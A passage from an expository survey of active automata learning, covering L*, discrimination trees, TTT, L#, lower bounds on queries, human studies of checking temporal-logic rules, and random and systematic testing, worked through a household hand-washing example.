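which is of order *kn*² + *n* log *m*. The length of the counterexample no longer multiplies the size of the table. With the washing task's numbers, the limit is 58 membership queries.

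L* keeps *E* closed under suffixes, so whenever a continuation is a column, the same continuation without its first event is one too. The shortcut of adding a single suffix can break this property, and the next hypothesis may then contradict the table it came from. Mascherbauer and Aichernig give a small example with one event, `a`, and the rule that a word must have at least two events. If *S* contains only the empty word, and the columns are the empty word and `aa`, the rows for the empty word and `a` are equal. The hypothesis then has one state and rejects everything, including `aa`, although the table contains a yes for that word. The learner can use this stored verdict as the next counterexample, so it doesn't need another equivalence query.

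### Discrimination trees

A table requires a verdict for every combination of history and continuation, even when one verdict would be enough. In the washing task, the person accepts `wmx` as it stands, which already identifies the state as "done", but the table has two more cells to fill for this history.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Each branching point contains a continuation and each leaf is a state. To find where a history leads, the learner starts at the top, asks about the history followed by the continuation at that point, and takes the yes branch or the no branch. This is called sifting. The final tree for the washing task works as follows:

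1. Ask about the history alone. If the person accepts it, the state is "done".
2. If not, add `m`. If the person accepts the result, the state is "washed".
3. If not, add `wm` instead. A yes means "not washed" and a no means "violated".

The tree grows along with the hypothesis. Each counterexample splits one leaf into two, and the learner stores the suffix from the binary search at the new branching point. It then re-sifts only the transitions that led to the old leaf. On the washing task, a learner with a discrimination tree and binary search asks four membership queries in the first round, nine in the second and eight in the third, 21 in all.

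The worst-case bound is still of order *kn*² + *n* log *m*, because a tree can be one long chain, as it is here. Sifting one history takes up to *n* − 1 questions in a chain, but about log₂ *n* in a balanced tree. The task with three pairs of colours has 27 states, and if its six colours are the only events, there are 162 transitions to place. Placing them could take 162 × 26 = 4,212 questions in a chain, but at most 162 × 5 = 810 in a balanced tree. The learner can't choose a balanced tree, because the tree's shape depends on the target and the counterexamples.

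The continuations in the tree can also be longer than necessary. If the person rejects the forgiving hypothesis with `mwmxxxxx`, the binary search returns the suffix `wmxxxxx`, and the learner then adds five unnecessary events to every history that reaches this branching point. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, treat such a suffix as temporary. Their algorithm looks for a replacement by putting a single event in front of a continuation it has already accepted as final. Here `m` is final, so the learner can replace the long suffix with `wm`.

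Isberner and colleagues tested TTT on models of a scheduler, a mutual-exclusion algorithm and a telephone system, with 50 to 664 states. TTT needed the fewest membership queries on all three, and 50 to 75 per cent fewer than an otherwise similar tree algorithm that keeps the long suffixes. They attribute the difference to the short suffixes being more general, so that they divide the states more evenly and produce better-balanced trees. *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025), which describes a widely used open-source library of learning algorithms, lists two newer algorithms, Lλ and TTTλ, that develop the idea further.

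### Learning from differences

The learners described so far group histories that look alike and split a group when later evidence shows that its members differ. L#, the algorithm in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, relies only on proven differences. Two histories are apart if the learner has seen the same continuation get different verdicts after them. No later answer from a truthful teacher can undo this, whereas two histories that look equal may turn out to differ at the next question.

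L# keeps all its answers in a tree of histories. The basis is a set of histories that are all apart from one another, so each leads to a different state. The frontier consists of the histories one event beyond the basis. The learner repeatedly does whichever of these is possible, and proposes a hypothesis only when nothing else is left to do:

- If a frontier history is apart from every member of the basis, it leads to a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis.
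- If the learner has no verdict yet on some frontier history, it asks for one.
- If a frontier history could still match two members of the basis, the learner takes a continuation that separates those two and asks about the frontier history followed by it.
- If every frontier history matches exactly one member of the basis, the learner builds the hypothesis and asks the equivalence query.

In the third case, the question always eliminates at least one candidate, because the two members of the basis got different verdicts with this continuation and the frontier history's verdict must differ from one of theirs. Sometimes it eliminates more. After the counterexample `mwm`, the learner has to place `mm`, which could still lead to "not washed", "washed" or "violated". If it asks about `mmwm`, the person says no. They accepted `wm` and `wwm`, so this answer eliminates both "not washed" and "washed".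 If the learner tries the continuation `m` first, the answer eliminates only "washed", and the learner needs a second question. L# therefore takes between 19 and 21 membership queries on the washing task, depending on which candidates it compares first.

The best known upper bound also follows from these rules. There are at most *kn* one-event extensions of basis histories, and each takes one question to get its initial verdict. Each extension can be apart from at most *n* − 1 members of the basis, because it leads to one of the *n* states. Every further question about an extension eliminates at least one candidate, so placing all the extensions takes at most *kn*(*n* − 1) more questions. Adding the *kn* initial verdicts gives *kn*². The empty word takes one more question, and the binary searches take at most (*n* − 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉. The total is again of order *kn*² + *n* log *m*, with at most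 *n* − 1 wrong hypotheses. Kruger and colleagues list several algorithms that reach this bound, including Rivest and Schapire's, TTT and L#.

The four methods compare as follows on the washing task. Each of them also asks three equivalence queries.

| Method | Membership queries in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Worst-case order |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with all prefixes | 4, 12, 27 | 43 | *kmn*² |
| Table with one suffix per counterexample | 4, 12, 13 | 29 | *kn*² + *n* log *m* |
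| Discrimination tree with binary search | 4, 9, 8 | 21 | *kn*² + *n* log *m* |
| L# | 4, 9, 6 to 8 | 19 to 21 | *kn*² + *n* log *m* |

If each verdict takes half a minute, the membership queries take over 21 minutes with L* and about ten minutes with L#. The three methods with the same worst-case order still differ by up to ten questions, which matters more to a person than to a computer.

Larger targets can also need far fewer questions than the worst case. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* reports that L# needed between *kn* and 4*kn* membership queries on models of network protocols and bank cards. The largest model had 66 states and 13 events, so *kn* is 858 and 4*kn* is 3,432, while *kn*² is 56,628. But these systems produce an output after every event, so each question gave the learner more information than a person's yes or no would. The count also excludes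 the many tests used in place of equivalence queries.

### What computers have verified

For decades, the guarantees for L* were proved by hand, separately from the programs people ran. Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote a version in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved the guarantees for the program itself. If the teacher's counterexamples are all genuine, the program stops with a result no larger than the minimal DFA. If the teacher also says yes only to correct hypotheses, the result is the minimal DFA.

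The proof that the program stops relies on the number of states still to be found, which falls with every counterexample. The learner never knows this number, so it appears only in the proof. Mascherbauer and Aichernig also ran the program with a teacher that tests each hypothesis on 500 random words of ten events and accepts it if it finds no disagreement. The program learned a four-state rule after two counterexamples. Random tests can miss an error, so the general correctness theorem does not cover that run. The result was still proved correct, because it had as many states as a DFA already known to be correct.

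The Lean proof does not include a bound on the number of questions. Wissmann proves one for L# in Agda, another language that checks proofs:

(*k* + 1) · *n* · (*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1) · ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1.

This limit includes both kinds of query. For *n* = 4, *k* = 3 and *m* = 3, it is 91. Wissmann's theorem is about Mealy machines, which produce an output at every transition, but the learner in the proof sees only the last output of each sequence. This is much like learning from a teacher who judges a course of action only once it is over. In the original analysis of L#, the learner sees every output, and the bound has the same order.

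## How many questions are unavoidable

A proof that every learner needs at least a certain number of questions must cover every possible strategy, including unknown ones. The usual proof uses an imaginary teacher who has not settled on a target but keeps a list of candidate languages and always gives the answer that removes the fewest. Every answer is true of all the remaining candidates, so the learner cannot tell that the teacher has no fixed target, and it cannot be sure of the target while two candidates remain. Real people do not choose their answers this way, but a person whose rule happened to be the last candidate on the list could truthfully give the same answers.

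### One hidden word

Suppose a door has a keypad with five keys, and the only acceptable course of action is one particular sequence of eight key presses. The minimal DFA for this rule has ten states. Nine record how much of the code has been entered, from nothing to all eight presses, and the tenth is a trap state reached after any mistake. In general, a DFA with *n* states over an alphabet of *k* symbols can accept a single word of length *n* − 2 and nothing else, and there are *k*^(*n*−2) possible choices for that word.

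A learner that asks only membership queries has to try the codes one at a time. The teacher answers no each time, which rules out only that code. After 390,624 questions, one code is left, and the learner still can't tell whether the person accepts it or accepts nothing at all. It therefore takes 5⁸ = 390,625 questions to distinguish this rule from the empty language. At half a minute each, that is 136 days without a break, even if the learner already knows that *n* is at most 10. Random guessing still takes about 195,000 attempts on average if every code is equally likely. *The query complexity of learning DFA* (1994) extends a lower bound on membership queries to learners that make random choices.

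The learner can find the keypad code with one equivalence query. It proposes that nothing is acceptable, and the only possible counterexample is the code. The query helps because it returns a counterexample. Angluin proves that the exponential bound still holds if the learner may propose whole rules but hears only yes or no, so a person who rejects a rule without giving a counterexample tells this learner almost nothing.

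### Equivalence queries alone

*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that a learner can't in general do without membership queries, although the keypad might suggest otherwise. If the teacher may choose any counterexample, no learner whose hypotheses are DFAs of polynomial size can identify every DFA with a polynomial number of equivalence queries.

The proof uses what Angluin calls approximate fingerprints. A word is an approximate fingerprint of a hypothesis if only a tiny share of the candidates classify it the same way as the hypothesis. When the teacher returns this word as a counterexample, the learner can rule out only that tiny share of the candidates.

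A household example illustrates the family of rules in the proof. Every morning for *r* days, a person makes *r* yes-or-no choices, such as whether a light is on or a window is open, and every evening they decide each one again. Each day, they care about only one choice and want it to be the same in the evening as in the morning. The choice that matters can differ from day to day, so there are *r*^*r* candidate rules. Each has a DFA with at most 3*r*² + 2 states, because the automaton only has to store one choice at a time.

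The argument uses two kinds of record. In a faithful record, every evening repeats its morning exactly, so all the candidates accept it. In a scrambled record, every evening differs from its morning in more than a quarter of the choices. A candidate accepts a scrambled record only if the choice that matters is unchanged every day, which is true of at most (3/4)^*r* of the candidates.

A small automaton can't distinguish faithful records from scrambled ones. It has too few states to give every morning its own, so two very different mornings must lead to the same state. Swapping one for the other on every day turns a faithful record into a scrambled one without changing whether the automaton accepts it. Every small hypothesis therefore either rejects a faithful record or accepts a scrambled one, and the teacher returns that record. A faithful record eliminates no candidates, and a scrambled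 one eliminates at most (3/4)^*r* of them.

For *r* = 100, the candidates have at most 30,002 states, and the argument holds for every hypothesis with up to three million states. The learner then needs more than three trillion equivalence queries. The proof is about how the count grows, so it gives no useful number for a rule as small as the washing task.

The negative result depends on restricting the learner to small DFAs. A learner that could propose any set of words would propose the set of words that most of the remaining candidates accept, and each counterexample would then remove at least half of the candidates. With *r* = 100 there are 10²⁰⁰ candidates, so 664 counterexamples would be enough. But no small DFA accepts exactly this set. Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proves the converse of Angluin's theorem, that a polynomial number of equivalence queries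 is enough for every class without approximate fingerprints. The negative result also depends on the teacher being free to choose any counterexample, and it can be avoided if the teacher always returns a smallest one.

### A bound for both kinds together

L* and its successors avoid both problems by combining the two kinds of question. Kruger and colleagues prove a limit on what any such combination can achieve. For every learning algorithm, every *n* ≥ 3 and every *k* ≥ 2, the numbers of questions in the worst case satisfy

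membership queries + (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1) · refuted equivalence queries ≥ (*k* − 1) · ⌊*n*/2⌋ · (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1).

An equivalence query is refuted when the teacher answers it with a counterexample. For *n* = 20 and *k* = 10, the right-hand side is 9 · 10 · 9 = 810. Kruger and colleagues improve on an older bound from *Algorithms for learning finite automata from queries* (Balcázar Navarro, Díaz Cort and colleagues, 1997). That bound is (*k* − 1)*n*²/16 for a similar weighted sum, which gives 225 for the same *n* and *k*.

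Kruger and colleagues use Mealy machines in their proof and note that it is easy to adapt to DFAs. A DFA version with 20 states and ten events has 19 states in a row, numbered 0 to 18, and a trap state. The event `a` moves the automaton one state along the row. Only state 18 is accepting, and another `a` there leads to the trap. In each of states 0 to 9, the other nine events are jumps, each leading to one of states 10 to 18 or to the trap. In states 10 to 18, every event except `a` leads to the trap.

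The learner may know all of this in advance, except where the 90 jumps land. To find where event `b` jumps from state 3, it can ask about `aaab` followed by some number of `a` events. The person accepts the word only if the jump landed exactly that many steps before state 18, so each question tests one landing place for one jump. There are ten possible places, and the teacher can say no nine times before only one is left. A counterexample to an equivalence query can immediately reveal where a jump lands. But no accepted word contains more than one jump, so the teacher can always find a counterexample that reveals at most one landing place. For each of the 90 jumps, the learner therefore needs either nine membership queries or one refuted equivalence query.

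One equivalence query thus replaces at most nine membership queries in this family. A learner that gets 19 counterexamples, the most that L# can need for 20 states, still needs at least 639 membership queries, which take over five hours at half a minute each. If the person takes longer than four and a half minutes to check a rule and find a counterexample, answering nine membership queries is faster. The maximum number of membership queries that one equivalence query can replace rises with the size of the target and reaches 49 for 100 states. It also depends heavily on the family. With the keypad, one equivalence query saves 390,625 membership queries.

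The combined bound is therefore weak for learners that use only one kind of question. With *n* = 20 and *k* = 10, it is only 810 queries, while a learner without equivalence queries needs 10¹⁸ membership queries to find a hidden word. For learners that use both kinds, the bound is fairly close to the best upper bound, whose main term *kn*² is 4,000 in this example. For large *n* and *k*, the upper bound is about four times the combined bound.

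*The query complexity of learning DFA* shows that a learner can reduce the number of equivalence queries by asking more membership queries. But L# sometimes needs at least *n* − 1 counterexamples. Kruger and colleagues prove this with another row of states, in which each state after the first has its own event that produces a special output there and nowhere else. L# identifies new histories using only continuations that have already separated two states, so it doesn't try a state's own event in that state until a counterexample contains it.

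### Counting the candidates

A simpler argument also gives a lower bound. Each yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and the teacher can always give the answer that leaves the larger one. The learner therefore needs at least log₂ *N* answers to single out one of *N* candidates. This is the number of bits needed to identify the target, where one bit is the information in an answer that halves the candidates.

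Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, count 26,617,614 different minimal DFAs with four states and three events, so at least one of them takes 25 membership queries to identify, even if the learner knows that there are four states. L# learned the washing task with 19 to 21 queries, which is possible because it also received two counterexamples, each of which can carry many bits, and because some targets take fewer queries than the worst one.

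For larger automata, Domaratzki and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the count. For the lower bound, they take a minimal automaton that uses only one event and add the transitions for the other *k* − 1 events in every possible way. Each of the *n* states then has *n* possible destinations for each added event, which gives *n*^((*k*−1)*n*) combinations. All the resulting automata are minimal and accept different languages. The number of bits is therefore about (*k* − 1)*n* log₂ *n*, plus smaller terms. The table includes those terms and uses *k* = 10:

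| | *n* = 20 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to single out one DFA | 801 to 828 | 6,085 to 6,226 |
| Combined lower bound, with no equivalence queries | 810 | 22,050 |
| Main term of the best upper bound, *kn*² | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The first two rows agree at 20 states almost by coincidence. The combined bound grows with *n*², while the number of bits grows only with *n* log *n*, so at 100 states the combined bound is more than three times the number of bits.

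The difference arises because an answer provides a full bit only if half the candidates would produce a yes and half a no. The family with the jumps has no such question. The first question about a jump tests one of ten landing places. A yes would identify the landing place and provide 3.3 bits, but the worst-case teacher says no, which leaves nine places and provides only 0.15 bits. The landing places of all 90 jumps contain 299 bits, and the learner needs 810 questions to find them, an average of 0.37 bits per question. With 100 states, each jump has 50 possible landing places, and the average falls to 0.12 bits. The keypad's code contains less than 19 bits, but the first no provides only about four millionths of a bit.

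The teacher's hostility accounts for only part of this. If each of the ten landing places is equally likely and the learner tries them in turn, it needs 5.4 questions per jump on average, or 486 for all 90. Most answers are still no, because a word that tests one possibility usually tests a wrong one. A learner can need far fewer questions only if the person's rule allows questions that divide the candidates more evenly, like those in a balanced discrimination tree.

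### The cost of long counterexamples

The lower bound has no term corresponding to the *n* log *m* in the upper bound, which comes from the binary searches. The automata with the jumps have no loops except the trap, so only the first few events of a counterexample can matter, however long it is. According to Kruger and colleagues, researchers asked in 1997 whether the term is necessary, and the question was still open in 2023. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026), which introduces a new variant of L#, has the same term in its upper bound.

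For L# itself, Kruger and colleagues prove that the term is necessary. Their teacher takes a shortest counterexample and inserts a long run of an event that changes nothing, like `x` in the washing task. The binary search has to halve this run again and again before it reaches the part that matters. If *k* is larger than *n*, L# needs at least

(*k* − 3) · *n* · (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1) · log₂(*m*/*n* − 1)

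questions in the worst case. With 20 states, 21 events and counterexamples of up to 20,500 events, the first part is 6,840 and the second is 190. Doubling the padding adds only 19 questions.

Other learners can avoid the term, but with a trade-off. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) gives a bound for regular languages that doesn't depend on *m*. Its learner measures the set of DFAs with at most *n* states that fit the answers so far by the set's Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the largest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every sequence of answers fits some candidate. For each word, the learner predicts the verdict that would leave the set with the larger dimension, so every wrong prediction reduces the dimension by at least one.

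The learner then has two ways to find a wrong prediction:

- If its predictions for all words together form a language with at most *n* states, it proposes that language, and any counterexample is a wrong prediction.
- If they don't, the Myhill–Nerode theorem provides *n* + 1 histories that the predictions treat as different. At most *n*(*n* + 1) words are enough to demonstrate these differences. No *n*-state DFA can agree with the predictions on all of these words, so when the learner asks about them, at least one prediction turns out to be wrong.

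The length of a counterexample doesn't matter because the learner uses only the verdict on it and never searches through its parts. The dimension is at most the number of bits from the counting argument, about *kn* log *n*. Each reduction may take about *n*² questions, and multiplying the two gives a total of order *kn*³ log *n*. Zhou (2024), in *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata*, points out that this total grows faster with *n* and that there is no guarantee the learner can do its own computations in a reasonable time. Ignoring constant factors, the total for *n* = 20 and *k* = 10 is about 346,000, compared with 4,000 plus 20 log₂ *m* for the usual methods, which is smaller for any counterexample a person could write down.

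### Learning with a limited lookahead

The hidden word is hard to find because the learner gets no sign of it until all eight keys are right. In many real systems, states can be told apart much sooner. Kruger and colleagues examined 46 models of network protocols and bank cards. For each model, they found the shortest sequence of events that separates each pair of states, and took the longest of these. One event was enough to separate any pair in 23 of the models, and two events were enough in more than two thirds.

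If the learner knows that *h* events are always enough to identify a state, it doesn't need equivalence queries. From every state it has discovered, it tries all sequences of *h* + 1 events. The first event leads to a neighbouring state, and the other *h* identify that state. Once this reveals no new states, the learner has found every state and transition. Kruger and colleagues prove that the method learns any such machine with at most *nk*^(*h*+1) output queries, which return the output after each event in a sequence. For *n* = 20 and *k* = 10, this is 2,000 queries if *h* = 1 and 20,000 if *h* = 2.

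They tested the method with *h* = 2 on 33 of the models and compared it with L#, using a standard testing method in place of equivalence queries. This testing method guarantees a correct result if the hypothesis is missing at most two states. The lookahead method needed fewer queries on all but one of the models. The difference was usually modest, but on the DropBear model, which has 17 states and 13 events, the lookahead method needed 35,254 queries and L# with testing needed 114,081.

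The washing task has *h* = 2, the length of the continuation `wm`. Because the learner gets only one verdict per word, it has to ask about shorter sequences separately, and the method takes 121 membership queries. That is about an hour of the person's time, compared with ten minutes for L#, but the person never has to check a whole rule or think of a counterexample. If the learner wrongly assumes that *h* = 1, it learns the lenient carer's rule, and the answers don't reveal the mistake. Kruger and colleagues say that assuming a known *h* is typically unrealistic, and that values above 3 are typically infeasible because the number of queries grows exponentially.

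The evidence from protocols probably makes people's rules look easier to learn than they are, because a person who judges only the finished task doesn't indicate progress along the way. A recipe with ten steps in a fixed order needs a lookahead of at least nine, because the states before and after the first step can be told apart only once the other nine steps are complete. The keypad has *h* = 8, and the method's limit at that value is over 19 million queries.

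Kruger and colleagues suggest designing systems to be easy to learn, for instance by adding a special input that makes the system output the name of its current state. A person can't do that, but they could often say whether later events could still make an unacceptable sequence acceptable. In the washing task, this extra answer distinguishes "not washed" from "violated" immediately, so one event of lookahead is enough and the number of questions falls from 121 to 40.

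## Whether a person can answer an equivalence query

To answer an equivalence query, a person has to compare the proposed automaton with their own intent, looking for both words it wrongly accepts and words it wrongly rejects.

A computer that had both rules as automata could do this easily by running them side by side on the same events and looking for a pair of states with different verdicts. When it compares the carer's four-state rule with the lenient three-state hypothesis, it reaches only six pairs, and the sixth gives the counterexample `mwm`. The carer can't use this method because nobody has written their rule down. They can only think of courses of action, judge them one at a time, and stop when they believe they have thought of enough.

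### How well people check formal rules

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic rules were easy for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a rule in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as positions change over time. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. On average they got 45 per cent of the 30 cases right, while guessing would have got a third right.

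Participants usually approved valid rules, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Wrongly approving a hypothesis harms a learner more than wrongly rejecting one, because approval ends the learning. Someone who rejects a correct hypothesis still has to find a counterexample, which doesn't exist.

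Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. Fifty-five participants each judged ten rules in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rule before approving it, or one losing route before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software also checked that the routes obeyed the rule. Accuracy was 67 per cent with this check, 66 per cent without it, and 62 per cent in the control group, which drew no routes. The differences were not significant, even though the groups that drew routes took about twice as long.

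The routes participants drew suggest why the extra work didn't help. When a rule allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but finding winning routes didn't lead them to a losing one. An equivalence query requires searching for a counterexample, which here is a route that obeys the rule but still loses. One participant had a better method for this, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

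These rules had 43 to 97 symbols, while the washing formula has seven, so people might do better on small tasks. But the experiments tested only whether a rule allows anything unacceptable, which is half of an equivalence query, and the participants had a simple, explicit goal to compare it with. The learner may also have to ask many times. If a person approves wrong rules 35 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a learner that must propose ten wrong hypotheses before the right one has about a one per cent chance of reaching it.

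### Pictures, sentences and examples

A diagram of the lenient hypothesis has three circles. The arrow for `m` leads from the first circle back to itself, but it should lead to a fourth circle, which is missing. The learner also can't give its states helpful names such as "not washed". *Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (2020) describes a teaching tool that puts less emphasis on the diagram. It runs a word through the machine one event at a time and checks a condition the student wrote for each state it reaches.

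Siu and colleagues compared raw formulas, decision trees and indented English. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. An English sentence can also be ambiguous about the point in dispute. For example, "Wash before you handle the medicine" naturally describes the strict rule, but many people would also use it for the lenient one.

People also misread the standard words of temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), half of one class of students thought that "x until y" does not require y ever to happen. Someone who read the washing formula this way would think it allows the assistant never to handle the medicine.

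People do better when they judge single sequences. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested researchers at a symposium on these logics. The attendees gave wrong answers 8 per cent of the time when they matched a sequence with a formula, 20 per cent when they described a formula in English, and 34 per cent when they wrote one. For students who had not yet had a lecture on the subject, the figures were 27, 48 and 66 per cent. A membership query should be easier than any of these tasks, because the person compares the sequence with their own intent and doesn't have to read a formula.

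Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic did well at using an interface to write and interpret restricted LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour. However, some of them ignored the constraints, and nobody had to find every way a rule could go wrong.

It therefore makes sense to show people behaviour. The developers of a tool for signal temporal logic, which *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes, found its generated examples useful for correcting their own formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested the idea on regular expressions, a compact notation for regular languages. One group of 50 people chose from a list of four candidate expressions. Two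 other groups of 50 classified words on which the candidates disagreed, and the software eliminated candidates according to their answers. The table gives the percentage of people who reached the right result:

| Pattern | Chose from the list | Classified words, list visible | Classified words, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with `b` in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
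| Valid dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |

Classifying words helped significantly with the first and third patterns and, when the list was hidden, with the times. None of the candidates for the dates was correct, and only 26 per cent of those who read the list noticed. Slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, report a similar study on temporal logic, in which people who knew almost nothing about the subject needed a median of 8 to 13 classifications to choose among three to nine formulas.

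Roy and Huang apply the same principle to up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Their learner identified all 36 target rules when it compared every remaining rival. When any sequence was allowed, it needed an average of 6.2 verdicts beyond an initial ten. A program supplied the verdicts, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol.

Without such a limit, examples may never be enough to identify the rule. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) shows that no finite set of labelled examples can separate "eventually p" from every rule of the form "p within the first n events". If the carer has accepted words of up to 50 events, their answers also fit a rule that somebody must handle the medicine within the first 50.

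### Testing a hypothesis on random words

Angluin's 1987 paper contains a substitute for the equivalence query. The learner draws random words from some distribution and asks the person to judge each one. Any word on which the person's verdict differs from the hypothesis is a counterexample, and the learner accepts the hypothesis if enough verdicts match it.

To see how many are enough, suppose that the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of the words in the distribution. One random word then agrees with it with probability less than 1 − ε, and *q* independent words all agree with probability less than (1 − ε)^*q*, which is at most e^(−ε*q*). The learner doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses it will have to test, so it allows a probability of δ/2 for wrongly accepting the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. These add up to no more than δ. For test number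 *i*, it needs e^(−ε*q*) ≤ δ/2^*i*, so

*q* ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2).

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses this substitute, which gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final hypothesis errs on at most a share ε of the words. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts this guarantee with the exact identification that a true equivalence query allows.

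For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the three tests in the washing task have these sizes:

| Hypothesis | Allowed chance of wrongly accepting it | Words to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 2.5% | 369 |
| Lenient rule | 1.25% | 439 |
| Correct rule | 0.625% | 508 |

If all three tests ran to the end, the person would judge 1,316 words, which would take about 11 hours at half a minute each. The table method with one suffix per counterexample needs only 29 membership queries for everything else.

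A test that refutes its hypothesis can stop at the first disagreement. Suppose the random words have ten events, each equally likely to be `w`, `m` or `x`. The first hypothesis is wrong on about 48 per cent of words and the lenient one on about 41 per cent, so each of these tests takes between two and three words on average. The third hypothesis is correct, so its test takes all 508 words, or more than four hours. The person therefore spends most of their time confirming a rule the learner has already found.

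Roy and Huang need fewer words because they test only the final hypothesis. They don't have to divide δ between several tests, so 300 words give the same guarantee. But the learner must fix the hypothesis before it draws the words. If the test fails and the learner changes its hypothesis, the new one must be tested on a new sample.

Sampling doesn't require the intent to be regular. For the rule requiring as many cups as guests, an automaton that counts up to 12 missing cups can pass if larger parties are rare enough. However, *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that the learner might never stop on a non-regular language, so the paper's method also limits the number of rounds.

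### Mistakes that random words miss

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the words. Suppose the learner samples from ordinary days in the household instead of generating random events. On one day in a thousand, somebody handles the medicine with unwashed hands, then washes and handles it again. The strict and lenient rules disagree only on days like this, so the lenient hypothesis errs on 0.1 per cent of the words. It has a 64 per cent chance of passing the 439-word test. The guarantee permits this because it allows errors on up to one per cent of words. Lowering ε to 0.001 would increase the second test to 4,383 words, which would take more than 36 hours of the carer's time.

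Random events make `mwm` common, but they work poorly for other rules. With the keypad, random key presses almost never produce the code, so the hypothesis that nothing is acceptable would almost certainly pass. The designer has to choose the distribution. In *Bridging the Gap* (2024), which learns models of a security architecture called Sancus, the sampler builds each attack by choosing at random among the actions that a specification allows next.

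The assistant can also change the distribution once it starts using the rule. Under the lenient rule, it can make up for a careless first handling by washing and then handling the medicine again. If it does this after every slip, it will produce words like `mwm` more often than people did in the sampled days, and the original error estimate will no longer apply.

### Systematic tests

Engineers who test software often use a complete test suite, a finite set of words that reveals every possible error as long as the real system has no more than a stated number of states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits the classic construction, the W-method, to Chow and Vasilevskii. In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) describe how the method builds each word from a history that leads to a known state, a sequence of up to *j* + 1 events,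 and one of the continuations that separate the known states. Here *j* is the number of states that the hypothesis may be missing, and the suite covers every possible sequence of up to *j* + 1 events.

For the lenient hypothesis, the suite for *j* = 0 contains exactly the 17 words whose verdicts the learner already has in its table. It therefore adds no questions and cannot reveal the mistake. For *j* = 1 there are 35 new words, and `mwm` is one of them. The suite for the correct four-state hypothesis grows as follows:

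| States that may be missing | New words to judge | Time at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 63 | about half an hour |
| 2 | 252 | about two hours |
| 3 | 819 | nearly seven hours |
| 4 | 2,520 | 21 hours |

If the learner can assume that at most two states are missing, systematic testing takes less of the person's time than the 508 random words, and it proves that the hypothesis is exactly right. If as many as three states could be missing, it takes more time than the random words.

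Each additional missing state multiplies the size of the test suite by roughly the number of events, which is three here but could easily be ten or more. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) explains that this exponential factor is unavoidable. The missing states could be arranged so that only one exact sequence of events would reveal them.

Kruger, Junges and Rot make the suites smaller by leaving some events out of the middle part. In their example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of the inputs change nothing in the hypothesis, and leaving them out shrinks the suite from 112 tests to 12. On the washing task, the learner could leave out `x` for the same reason, but it might then miss the rule of a carer who wants a fresh wash after several other events in a row. The learner can't check in advance which events are safe to leave out, so Kruger, Junges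 and Rot combine several restricted suites and gradually favour those that have found counterexamples.

### Simulators, records and complaints

When the target is a piece of software, running the program can supply the verdicts. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) looks for counterexamples by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. A simulated home can generate courses of action just as easily, but it doesn't contain the carer's intent, so the carer still has to judge them. The simulation does, however, leave out sequences that can't happen. In Roy and Huang's simulated environments, the learner needed an average of 2.5 verdicts beyond the initial ten, compared with 6.2 when any sequence was possible.

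*Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) describes how a learner can check its hypothesis against a collection of labelled examples and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. If the examples are verdicts the person has already given, the person has no further questions to answer for this check. But a year of daily records has only a 31 per cent chance of including an event that happens on one day in a thousand.

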